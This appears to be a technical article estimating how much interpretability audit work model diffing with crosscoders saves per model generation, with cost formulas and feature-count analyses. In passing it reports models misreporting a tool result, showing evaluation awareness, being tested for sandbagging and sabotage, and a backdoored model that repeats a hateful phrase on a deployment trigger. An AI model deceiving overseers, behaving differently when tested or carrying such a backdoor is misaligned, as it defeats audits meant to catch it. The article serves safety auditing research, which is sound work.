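# Estimating how much interpretability audit work model diffing saves per model generation

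## What an interpretability audit costs and what comparing versions could save

An interpretability audit examines a language model's internal activity, alongside its behaviour, to find safety problems or rule them out. Developers run these audits before releasing a model, and sometimes give outside testers access too. Much of the work has to be repeated for each new version, because auditors can't assume that what they learned about the old version's internals still holds. Model diffing means comparing two models' internals or behaviour to find what differs. If the comparison reliably shows what changed, auditors can review the changes and reuse the rest of their findings.

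How much comparing versions saves depends on where an audit's money and time go. A good part goes to work that comparing internals cannot shorten, so a new version that shares 95 per cent of its features with the old one will not be 95 per cent cheaper to audit.

### A feature, its label and a test of it

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, each activation has 4,096 entries. A single entry rarely means anything, because the model represents more concepts than the vector has entries. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed patterns across all the entries that can be present more or less strongly. A feature is a direction that ideally stands for one concept.

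To find features, researchers train a dictionary. The usual kind is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features out of a large stock. For a sense of scale, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used a dictionary of 131,072 features, of which about 200 are active on a typical token. (Theirs covered two models at once, a variation explained below.)

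Another language model, Claude Opus 4.1, labelled each of their features with a short description after reading the passages on which the feature was most active. For example, it labelled one feature in Qwen3-8B as alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Such a label is a guess from correlation, and the feature might only have tracked Chinese politics as a topic. The researchers therefore steered the model by adding the feature's direction to its activations, or subtracting it, and watched the output. Qwen normally refuses a question about Tiananmen Square, but it wrote something close to propaganda when they added the direction and gave a more truthful answer when they subtracted it. Over 30 prompts, Claude's ratings of alignment with party narratives rose and fell with the steering in Qwen, and barely moved when the researchers tried the same in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Prompts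 about other countries also produced text about the Chinese party, so the feature does not represent propaganda in general.

That is a lot of checking for one feature out of 131,072.

### The steps of an audit

A full dictionary-based audit runs roughly as follows.

1. The auditors run the model over a large body of text and store its activations from one or more layers. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million aligned tokens from each pair of models, half from web pages and half from chats.
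2. They train a dictionary on the stored activations.
3. A language model labels the features. The auditors can also test a label by asking a model to match it to the passages on which the feature is active.
4. They search the labels for anything suspicious, such as deception or censorship.
5. They validate the suspects by steering, by behavioural tests and by reading transcripts.
6. They report what they found to whoever decides on the release.

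The work of collecting and training depends on the size of the model and the amount of text, labelling on the number of features, and validation on the number of suspect features. There can be many suspects because labels are unreliable guides to what a feature does. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, for instance, the automatic pipeline gave one feature the general label "OpenAI", and only steering showed that it makes the model identify itself as ChatGPT.

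### What a published audit contained in 2026

Few developers describe their audits in detail. One of the fuller accounts is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model. The audit in Anthropic's card differs from the six steps in ways that affect an estimate.

Anthropic trained one SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. It used a snapshot from the middle of post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. It then checked that the SAE also worked on other snapshots, and found that the reconstruction error and the number of active features stayed stable. The team listed concepts in advance, including deception, distress and awareness of being under evaluation, and used pairs of contrasting texts to find the matching features, rather than starting from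 a label for every feature. It tracked those features through a fraction of the post-training transcripts and used a Claude-based filter to pick out transcripts for closer review.

Two other tools supplemented the dictionary. Attribution graphs trace the causal links between features that lead to a given output. Activation oracles are copies of the model that Anthropic fine-tuned to take an activation as input and explain it in plain language.

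One case illustrates how much work it can take to investigate a single suspicion. Behavioural tests had found cases where the model misreported a tool's output. In one, the tool returned 492, the right answer was 491, and the model claimed that the tool had returned 491. Features related to bugs and deception were active, so the team looked for intent to deceive. An attribution graph supported a milder explanation, that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question and this earlier result outweighed the tool's. But deception features became active just after the model wrote the number, and the output of an activation oracle was consistent with this. Anthropic concluded that the substitution was not deliberate but that the model then registered its own statement as misleading. Reaching this conclusion took a dictionary, a graph, an oracle and some extra sampling, and people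 had to interpret all the results.

The card also has a short section on model diffing. Staff manually inspected the features whose activity rose or fell most between several post-training checkpoints. Features for AI in science fiction became less active on tests that tempt the model to misbehave, and features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on honesty tests. Nothing looked especially worrying. The same exercise had been more productive on the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it revealed a dramatic rise in evaluation awareness.

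The model also went through a large amount of testing that did not use its internals. An automated behavioural audit included about 2,400 investigations per model. Graders checked 1,000 transcripts for signs of deliberate underperformance, and a researcher read the ones they flagged. The UK AI Security Institute spent three working days testing whether the model would sabotage safety research. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, received its first checkpoint on 24 January and found that the model often remarked on being tested. Apollo decided that useful experiments would take too long and gave no formal assessment.

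Later audits rely even less on the dictionary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, bases its main internal analysis on a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns an activation directly into a sentence or two of explanation. A Claude-based investigator used it on transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, to find where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. An audit of this design has no list of features to label, and its cost depends on the number of transcripts, so saving work on feature labels would not reduce it. Whether an estimate for a dictionary-based audit applies to such a case depends on which steps the auditors perform.

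### Reviewing the changes instead of the whole

Programmers have long had tools that compare two versions of a program and show only the lines that differ. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a plain-language companion to Jiralerspong and Bricken's paper, gives the example of an update that changes 50 lines in a million-line program. Reviewers read those 50 lines instead of rereading the whole program.

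*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of doing the same with neural networks to OpenAI's Clarity Team, an interpretability group, in 2018. Chris Olah, a member of that team, presented it as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019. The hope was that auditors could judge a model's safety by how it had changed from one already in use. But they lacked a way to line up the internals of two models feature by feature, and in October 2024 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic proposed the crosscoder to do this.

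A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on two or more models at once. It takes in the models' activations on the same text and rebuilds them from a single list of features, with a separate direction for each feature in each model. When two models are compared, a feature that helps rebuild both is shared, and its old label may still fit. Features that help rebuild only one model are exclusive to it, and those exclusive to the new version need review. Jiralerspong and Bricken used a variant that reserves part of the dictionary for each model, and found the party-alignment feature in the part reserved for Qwen.

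The software comparison makes the method look better than it is in at least three respects. A programmer's diff is exact, so any line it does not mark is identical in both versions. A crosscoder is a trained approximation, and a feature it lists as shared may still play a somewhat different role in the new model. The programmer's diff also takes almost no computation, whereas a crosscoder requires GPU time before anyone can start reviewing. Finally, every line a programmer's diff marks is a real change, while Anthropic warns that one comparison of models can bring up thousands of features, of which only a small fraction may correspond to real risks. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the features their method marks as exclusive capture no meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend using it as a first screen, followed by verification.

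The software comparison also depends on an unstated condition, that somebody reviewed the old version properly. If the earlier audit missed a dangerous feature and the new version still has it, a diff will show it as unchanged.

### The saving as a formula

To put a number on the saving, set the budget of a fresh audit beside that of an audit built on a diff:

C_fresh = A + D + N·l + M·v + R

C_diff = A′ + D′ + (q·N + s)·l + M′·v + R

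S = 1 − C_diff / C_fresh

S is the saving as a share of the fresh audit's cost. The terms line up like this:

| Work | Fresh audit | Diff-based audit | Usual unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting activations | A | A′ | GPU-hours |
| Training the dictionary | D | D′ | GPU-hours |
| Labelling features | N·l | (q·N + s)·l | model queries |
| Validating suspects | M·v | M′·v | expert hours, queries, GPU-hours |
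| Work the diff does not touch | R | R | expert hours, queries |

N is the number of features in the dictionary and l is the cost of labelling one. M is the number of features that the auditors validate and v is the cost of validating one. The changed share, q, is the fraction of features that an auditor must treat as new or altered; measuring it is a separate problem. The auditors also recheck a sample of s old labels to see whether they still fit. R covers behavioural tests, outside testing, report writing and any other work that stays the same. The formula assumes that both dictionaries have the same number of features, which is a simplification because a crosscoder needs room for the features of two models.

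Subtracting one budget from the other shows when a diff pays for itself. It does so if

(1 − q)·N·l − s·l > (A′ − A) + (D′ − D) + (M′ − M)·v

The left side is the labelling that the auditors avoid, minus the spot checks. The right side is what the comparison adds. The first two differences are usually positive because a crosscoder needs activations from two models and has more to learn from them, though auditors who kept the old model's activations can avoid part of that. The third can be positive or negative, since a diff may leave the auditors fewer suspected problems to investigate or may produce many false alarms that they would never have looked at otherwise.

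R does not appear in the inequality, so it doesn't affect whether a diff is worth doing. But it strongly affects S, because both budgets include it, which makes the diff's saving a smaller share of the total.

### Putting GPU-hours, queries and expert hours in one unit

The formula adds quantities in different units, and published figures rarely convert them. For each pair of models, Jiralerspong and Bricken ran three H100 GPUs (a common data-centre chip) for about 24 hours to collect activations and one H100 for about 24 hours to train the crosscoder, a total of about 96 GPU-hours. Each experiment also took about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 for labelling and related work, or nearly four for every feature in the dictionary. These figures exclude preliminary experiments, tuning and the researchers' own hours.

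Labelling and computing can be compared in dollars. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, 500,000 labelling queries cost $10,000 if each has 2,000 tokens of input and 100 of output. The 96 GPU-hours of computing cost $288 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. The query lengths and the GPU price are guesses, and a cheaper model could write the labels, but the estimates would have to be off by a combined factor of about 35 before computing cost as much as labelling. This comparison is for models of 8 to 20 billion parameters. A frontier model costs far more to run, so computing could then cost more than labelling.

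Suppose, again with invented figures, that a fresh dictionary needs $144 of computing, half as much as the diff. Suppose also that the auditors validate 100 suspects at $100 each under either method, and that R is $30,000. The fresh audit then costs $50,144. If the changed share is 5 per cent and the auditors spot-check another 1 per cent of the labels, the diff-based audit costs $40,888. This cuts labelling by 94 per cent but the whole budget by only 18 per cent. Even if nothing had changed and the auditors skipped the spot checks, they would save less than 20 per cent, because labelling is less than a fifth of the fresh budget. Without R in either budget, the same diff saves 46 per cent, so the meaning of a claimed saving depends on whether the budget includes R.

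Audits have deadlines, so time matters as well as money, and an inexpensive step can still be slow. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview records that the company held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version of the model widely. Jiralerspong and Bricken's two computing steps, run one after the other on their hardware, would have taken twice that long before anyone had read a label. More GPUs would shorten the wait, but experts are harder to add at short notice. A team short of experts may therefore care more about hours of expert attention than about dollars, and could reasonably calculate S for those hours alone.

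### Which audit the diff replaces

The formula's baseline is a fresh dictionary, meaning an SAE trained from scratch on the new version with every feature labelled anew. This baseline is well defined, but it is also the one most favourable to diffing, and a given team might not otherwise have chosen it.

An option that takes less work is to apply the old dictionary unchanged to the new version. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as another kind of model diff, which finds the old features that are active on a given prompt in the new model but were not in the old one. The Opus 4.6 audit did something close to this by using one SAE across snapshots. No new dictionary has to be trained, and the old labels can be reused with only spot checks. Measured against that baseline, a crosscoder will usually have a negative S. The reason to train one anyway is that the old dictionary can only show the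 new model using old concepts in new places, and has no entry for a concept that first appeared in the new version.

Auditors could also compare behaviour instead of internals, by giving both versions the same prompts and having a language model describe how the answers differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, improved a method of this kind and found that it performed about as well as one that uses SAEs, while tending to bring out more abstract differences. This weakens the cost argument for crosscoders. If the aim is to learn how two versions behave differently, the sensible baseline may be a method like this, which doesn't require collecting activations or training a dictionary.

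Comparing written answers is less useful when the problem does not show in the text. In one test on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed an internal direction linked to evaluation awareness, and the model almost stopped mentioning that it might be under test. An activation oracle still found signs of that awareness in a fairly large share of the transcripts, which a comparison of written answers would have missed.

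### The same problems at the same rate

S is meaningful only under equal detection, that is, when the two audits find the same problems at the same rate. Otherwise, an audit may take less work because it misses problems, and the formula counts that as a saving. An auditor who does nothing would save 100 per cent. Similarly, if the crosscoder fails to separate out a feature, S rises because nobody labels or validates that feature.

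Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five crosscoders of their new type on the same pair of models, varying the random starting point and the space reserved for exclusive features. The broad party-alignment feature appeared in all five. A feature for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in four, and narrower features for particular Chinese government positions, such as the one on Taiwan, appeared in only two or three. An auditor with the budget for a single run could easily have missed the narrow ones. Training several crosscoders would help, but each extra run adds to D′. The two researchers argue that for safety work a missed feature is worse than a false alarm. That is sensible, but it also means accepting a larger M′.

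This problem may be worst where the estimated saving is largest. Two releases built on the same pretrained base, the model produced by the long first stage of training, should differ least, so q should be low and S high. But according to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), existing crosscoder methods are not sensitive enough to recover the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning leaves within a single architecture. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that their method can also struggle when comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. A low measured q can therefore mean either that little changed or that the crosscoder missed the changes. Distinguishing the two requires a test with known problems planted in the new version. Until someone runs one, S is best read as an upper limit on the saving.

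## Measuring the share of features that changed

To estimate q, auditors have to decide for each feature whether the new version still uses it as the old one did. They can do this by comparing the two directions that a crosscoder gives each feature. The result depends heavily on how the crosscoder learns its features and on what counts as a change. For one pair of small models, published counts support both a q of 0.2 per cent and a q of 33 per cent.

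### From two models to one number

The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a layer and a body of text, run both versions on the text, and store their activations.
2. Train a crosscoder on the paired activations.
3. Measure the length of each feature's direction in each model, and use the two lengths to class the feature as old-only, new-only or shared.
4. For each shared feature, check whether the two directions agree.
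5. Add the new-only features to the shared ones whose directions disagree, and divide by the number of features that the new version uses.

Old-only features don't count toward q because they need no new labels. Auditors should still read the existing labels for these features, since a feature that has disappeared may have been part of a safeguard.

For each token, the crosscoder gives every feature a single strength fᵢ, which is zero for most of them, and multiplies the feature's direction in each model by it. Training makes a loss as small as possible, averaged over many tokens. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a 2025 update from Anthropic, write the loss for two models in this form:

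L = ‖x_old − x̂_old‖² + ‖x_new − x̂_new‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ · (‖dᵢ,old‖ + ‖dᵢ,new‖)

The vector x_old is the old model's activation, x̂_old is the crosscoder's reconstruction of it, and dᵢ,old is the direction of feature i in the old model. Double bars denote a vector's length, or norm. The two squared terms measure how badly the reconstructions fit. The rest is a penalty, weighted by λ, that keeps the number of active features small. It is called an L1 penalty because it adds up sizes without squaring them.

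The penalty produces exclusive features because it counts the two lengths separately. Suppose a feature has length 1 in the new model and 0.1 in the old one. Dropping the old direction reduces the sum of the lengths from 1.1 to 1. If the penalty instead used the length of both directions joined into one vector, dropping the old direction would reduce it only from 1.005 to 1, so there would be almost no pressure to remove it. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that this kind of joint penalty does not lead to exclusive features.

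### Classing features by length and direction

The directions belong to the part of the crosscoder called the decoder, so the usual measure for step 3 is the relative decoder norm:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢ,new‖ / (‖dᵢ,old‖ + ‖dᵢ,new‖)

R is 0 for a feature that helps rebuild only the old model, 1 for a feature that helps rebuild only the new one, and 0.5 for a feature with equal lengths in both. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues treat features with R below 0.05 or above 0.95 as exclusive to one model.

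Step 4 uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The values for the five features below are invented.

| Feature | Length in old model | Length in new model | R | Cosine | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | Old-only |
| B | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | – | New-only |
| C | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.97 | Shared |
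| D | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.05 | Shared, but altered |
| E | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | Depends on the cut-off |

The new version uses four of these features. If only B counts as changed, q is 25 per cent. Counting D as well makes it 50 per cent, and counting E too makes it 75 per cent.

Feature E shows that the cut-off matters. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use a slightly different formula, which divides the difference between the two lengths by the larger one and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. They call a feature exclusive to the new model if it scores above 0.9. E passes with 0.91, but its R is well below Anthropic's cut-off of 0.95. A score of 0.9 on their scale corresponds to an R of only 0.83, so two teams reporting "exclusive" features may be counting different things.

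The cosine check works only when both versions come from the same pretrained base, because their activations then share a coordinate system. Two models trained separately from scratch need not store the same concept along the same direction. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared two such five-layer models, an ordinary dense model and a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. A standard crosscoder classed many features as shared although their directions had a cosine near zero. The researchers conclude that the crosscoder overestimates what the models have in common. That may be right, but one would also expect a cosine near zero for a concept that two unrelated models both learned.

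They then used an improved crosscoder and looser cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7, under which a feature can count as exclusive even if its direction in the other model is 60 per cent as long. They found 910 features exclusive to the mixture of experts, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 18,940 shared. If the mixture of experts were the new version, q would be 4.6 per cent (910 of the 19,850 features it uses) before any check of directions. That is suspiciously low for two models with no training in common.

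### The first figure, from Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024 Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model. The features fell into three clear groups by relative decoder norm, with 4,000 to 5,000 exclusive to each model. Counting only those exclusive to the finished model gives a q of 0.4 to 0.5 per cent.

Almost all of the shared features had closely aligned directions, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or negative. The researchers did not investigate these in depth, but suspected that the finished model used a concept from the base model in a new way, a change an auditor would want to know about. If "a few thousand" means 2,000 to 5,000, counting them as changed raises q to between 0.6 and 1 per cent, so q may double.

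Both results are very low, given that one model continues text and the other is an assistant. They are not enough to conclude that 99 per cent of an old audit can be reused, because most of the exclusive features were hard to interpret at first sight and the team described the work as preliminary. The crosscoder also covered only one layer, in the middle of the model. Minder and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning mostly changed the upper layers, so the figure may be too low for the model as a whole.

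### Features that only look new

Minder and colleagues found that the old model often has a feature even when the feature's direction in that model has length zero, which should indicate that the feature is absent. They identified two ways in which the L1 penalty makes an old feature look new.

They call one of these complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the new model and 0.15 in the old one, and λ is 0.4. With the feature's activation held at 1, the loss from each model is (s − d)² + 0.4·d, where s is the true strength and d is the learned length. The loss is smallest at d = s − 0.2, or at d = 0 if s is below 0.2. The learned length is therefore 0.8 in the new model and 0 in the old one. R is then exactly 1, even though the feature exists in both models and has only become stronger.

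The other is latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for a feature). Suppose both models represent a concept with a vector of length 1, and its activation on some token is 2. A single shared feature adds 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the penalty. An old-only copy and a new-only copy together add 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4 and rebuild the activations equally well, so the loss does not favour the shared feature. The split can also use fewer dictionary entries. If each model also uses the concept on some text where the other does not, an accurate description needs three features, but two exclusive ones give the same loss.

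The team compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, at layer 13 of 26. Their L1 crosscoder contained 109 pairs of features, one base-only and one chat-only, that pointed in nearly the same direction. About 60 per cent of these pairs were active mainly in different contexts. In those cases the two models share the concept but use it differently, so an auditor would not want to dismiss every such pair as an error.

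To check the apparent chat-only features one by one, Minder and colleagues devised a test called latent scaling. It takes a feature's contribution to the chat model, f(x)·d_chat, and finds the multiple β that best fits a target vector y(x) over many tokens:

minimise over β: Σₓ ‖β · f(x) · d_chat − y(x)‖²

The researchers fit β for each model against two targets, then divide the base model's β by the chat model's. The first target is the reconstruction error, computed without the feature's own contribution. A sizeable ratio here means that the base model has the feature but the crosscoder failed to include it, a sign of complete shrinkage. The second target is the reconstruction itself. A high ratio here means that other features already represent the concept in the base model, a sign of decoupling. The researchers count a feature as truly chat-specific if the ratio is below 0.2 for the error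 and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only features failed, so the team replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK. For a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK keeps the n × k strongest feature activations and sets the rest to zero; the team used k = 100. BatchTopK does not penalize length, so weak directions need not shrink to zero. It also makes splitting a concept into two copies wasteful, because the copies use two of the n × k activations when one would do.

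Both crosscoders had 73,728 features. Each share in this table is the published count divided by that number, and the last row is the remainder.

| Class | L1: features | L1: share | BatchTopK: features | BatchTopK: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 1.9% | 5 | under 0.01% |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 4.3% | 134 | 0.2% |
| Shared | 53,569 | 72.7% | 62,373 | 84.6% |
| In between, or inactive | 15,546 | 21.1% | 11,216 | 15.2% |

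For the same two models and layer, changing the training rule cuts the chat-only share by a factor of 24. The smaller group is also better. Most of its 134 features pass the latent scaling test, and many have a clear meaning, such as a user stating something false or asking for a summary. Another feature responds to requests for harmful instructions. When the researchers added its direction while the model answered a question about making cheese, the model first refused, citing the need for specific knowledge and safety precautions, then gave some general information.

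The pattern also held for two Llama models, of 1 and 8 billion parameters. Minder and colleagues also examined an L1 crosscoder that another team had trained on the same Gemma models and layer. Of its 16,384 features, 265 (1.6 per cent) were chat-only, compared with 4.3 per cent in their own. The two crosscoders differed in dictionary size and training text. The other team had not used Gemma's chat template, the fixed markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 40 per cent of the chat-only features are active mainly on those markers. A measured q therefore also depends on whether the text contains the situations in which the versions differ.

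BatchTopK probably has the opposite bias, against features exclusive to one model. The rule ranks a feature by its total value for both models, so a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model ranks above an exclusive one that reduces it by 1 in a single model. When Minder and colleagues chose the active features separately for each model, they found more chat-only features but also more decoupling, and no more features passed their test. *Delta-Crosscoder* attributes the changes that crosscoders miss after narrow fine-tuning to the same bias, since features that are rare and contribute little to the reconstruction are seldom among the limited number selected.

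The table leaves out the directions of shared features, which could change the estimate of q considerably. In the L1 crosscoder, 90 per cent of the shared features had a cosine above 0.9 between their two directions. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, only 61 per cent did. If an auditor treated the other 39 per cent, about 24,300 features, as altered, q would rise from 0.2 to 33 per cent. A cosine of 0.85 may well be harmless, though, and Lindsey and colleagues were worried about correlations near zero or below. Switching to BatchTopK leaves fewer features that look new but more whose direction has moved, so it does not simply make q smaller.

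### Broad features, and equal numbers on both sides

Even a correct count of exclusive features can understate how much a model has changed. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned versions of smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things.

They reproduced this with artificial data whose true features they knew. When the dictionary had 4,096 places for 450 true features, exclusive and shared features were active equally often. When it had 1,024 places for 700, the exclusive ones became much more active. They attribute this to competition for space. A shared feature incurs the penalty twice but also reduces the error in both models, so its net benefit is twice as large. An exclusive feature has to represent more to be worth including, so it combines several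 concepts. Real models have far more features than any dictionary can hold, so this competition is the normal case.

One exclusive feature counted in q may therefore represent several changes. If 0.45 per cent of the features are new-only and each is active ten times as often as a shared one, they account for about 4 per cent of all feature activity in the new model. This is only an illustration, because the 0.45 per cent and the tenfold difference come from different pairs of models. It does suggest that an exclusive feature may take more work than average to label and validate.

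As a remedy, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues propose designating some features as shared from the start, about 10,000 out of 250,000, and reducing the penalty on them to between a tenth and a fifth of the normal level. These features absorb much of what the models have in common, which made the exclusive features less active and easier to interpret. In the team's test on a model trained to repeat a hateful phrase whenever a deployment tag appeared, about 90 per cent of the exclusive features related to that behaviour.

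The two models also always had nearly the same number of exclusive features, with or without the remedy. If fine-tuning mainly added abilities, the newer model should have more. The artificial data did not reproduce the pattern, and neither Gemma crosscoder trained with the L1 penalty showed it, with 3,176 chat-only features against 1,437 base-only in one and 265 against 98 in the other. Removing chat transcripts from the training text reduced the number of exclusive features by about 20 per cent, but the split between the models was no less even. The team considered it one plausible explanation that fine-tuning adjusts when a concept is active, so that the same concept appears as an exclusive feature in each model, in slightly different forms. If so, many features that seem new are revisions of old ones. They still count towards q, but an auditor who finds the old counterpart has less work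 to do.

Training an ordinary SAE on the difference between the two models' activations, chat minus base, avoids the competition with shared features. Researchers did this for the same Gemma pair and found many more chat-specific features than with the BatchTopK crosscoder, and these features are easy to interpret. An SAE trained on the chat model alone, followed by latent scaling, also finds many more. The difference SAE cannot supply q directly because its dictionary describes only differences, so it gives no count of unchanged features. With the chat-model SAE, the share of features that pass the latent scaling test is close to the quantity in the cost formula, but auditors have to train a new dictionary, which they may have hoped to avoid.

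### Shares that someone chose in advance

In some crosscoders, researchers set the share of exclusive features before training instead of measuring it. Jiralerspong and Bricken used one such variant, the dedicated feature crosscoder, and tried reserving 1, 3 and 5 per cent of the features for each model. At 5 per cent, with 131,072 features, about 6,550 are exclusive to each model, regardless of how much the models differ. *Delta-Crosscoder* sets aside 80 per cent of its dictionary for features that are not shared. These designs help to find differences, but their preset shares don't measure how much a model changed, so they cannot be used as q in the formula.

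### How much two dictionaries differ when nothing has changed

Two SAEs differ even when they are trained on the same model, so auditors who lack a crosscoder might miscount the changed features if they train one SAE on the old version and another on the new one, then count the features without a match.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting values. They paired features across runs to maximise the average cosine similarity, and counted a pair as the same feature if the similarity was at least 0.7 on both the input and output sides of the SAE. For a layer of Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, only 30 per cent had a counterpart in the other run. For a layer of the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features, 42 per cent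 did. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features appeared in only one run.

An auditor who compared two such dictionaries for Llama would therefore conclude that 70 per cent of the features had changed, even though the model had not. The overlap rose with longer training but fell as dictionaries grew, which is a problem for frontier models. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than those with a TopK rule, which keeps a fixed number of features per token. The ranking is the opposite for crosscoders, where the L1 penalty creates false differences.

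In a later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement between seeds. They trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if any feature in that run's dictionary had an output direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, a feature recurred in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About 52 per cent of the features recurred in almost every run and 10 per cent in almost none. The two results do not contradict each other, because this study used a smaller model, smaller dictionaries and a less strict matching rule than the Llama test.

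Removing unstable features from the reconstruction also did far less damage than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for how rarely those are active. The labels of unstable features more often described fragments of words or punctuation. Longer training made more features stable at first, but about 8 per cent remained unstable after 10 billion tokens. As a group, the unstable features cover a similar region of the model's activations in every run, but each run divides that region differently. The lack of a matching feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lost something. It doesn't prove that the unmatched feature is irrelevant either, since Paulo and Belrose found that some features present in only one run had clear and accurate labels.

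This disagreement between runs sets a noise floor, and auditors can estimate it by training two dictionaries on the old version with different seeds. If m₀ is the share of features that match between those two, and m₁ is the share that match between an old and a new dictionary, a rough correction is

q ≈ 1 − m₁ / m₀

If m₀ is 42 per cent and m₁ is 40 per cent (both invented values), q is about 5 per cent. But if m₀ varies between 40 and 44 per cent from one pair of seeds to the next, q could be from 0 to 9 per cent. The correction also assumes that stable and unstable features change at the same rate. A team could reduce the noise by comparing only features that recur across several old dictionaries, but each extra dictionary takes more computing time. Using the same seed for both versions would raise the overlap, but part of that overlap might come from the shared starting values.

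A crosscoder avoids the matching problem because it learns one list of features for both models, but its results still vary randomly from run to run. Some of the narrow features that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in one run were missing from others, so a q based on a single crosscoder has an unknown margin of error.

### A share of features is not a share of behaviour

A q of 1 per cent does not mean that 99 per cent of the new version's behaviour is old. Minder and colleagues used a method called patching to test how much of the difference in behaviour their features capture. They took the Gemma base model's activations at the middle layer, added the chat contributions of chosen features, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then compared the predicted next token with that of the unaltered chat model.

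The measure of the remaining gap was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of probabilities P and Q over the possible next tokens t, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ P(t) · log(P(t) / Q(t))

The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as they become more different. If the chat model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the patched model gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.51 (with natural logarithms).

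The researchers used 512 chat exchanges and started from the unmodified base activations. Patching in all the features reduced the divergence by 59 per cent over full responses and 78 per cent over the first nine tokens measured (they skipped the very first token of each response). The early tokens matter because the two models diverge most there, more than three times as much as on the average token. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did about equally well, even though one yielded 24 times as many chat-only features as the other.

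The team took the 3,176 BatchTopK features weighted most towards the chat model and split them in half by relative norm. The top half, 2.2 per cent of the dictionary, reduced the early divergence by 50 per cent, while the bottom half reduced it by 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, relative norm did not identify the influential features, but latent scaling did. When those features were split by relative norm, the bottom half reduced the early divergence more than the top half.

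The changes that the dictionary misses are a more serious concern for an audit. Patching in every feature still left 41 per cent of the divergence over full responses. Minder and colleagues also ran the opposite test, in which they kept the base model's reconstruction and added only the chat model's reconstruction error, the part of its activations that the crosscoder fails to rebuild. This removed slightly more of the divergence than the features did over full responses, but much less over the first nine tokens. The features therefore capture how a chat response begins better than how it continues. An auditor could review every feature in the dictionary and still not see whatever lies in the error.

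The SAE trained on activation differences does better here. For the same Gemma models, its reconstruction closed 88 per cent of the gap and its error closed only 30 per cent. The two figures can add up to more than 100 because the effects overlap. This is a good reason to run a difference SAE alongside the crosscoder that supplies q when the purpose is to find what changed in behaviour.

### Reporting q as a range

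No single method gives the correct q, so an estimate needs a low and a high figure, each with its definition. The low figure should count the new-only features of a BatchTopK crosscoder that pass the latent scaling test. The high figure should also include shared features whose directions have moved, and features between the cut-offs that are weighted towards the new version. The published counts for the Gemma pair are only enough to approximate each figure, as a share of the whole dictionary.

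| What counts as changed | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only features, before latent scaling | 4.3% | 0.2% |
| Chat-only features, plus shared ones with a cosine of 0.9 or less | 11.6% | 33.2% |

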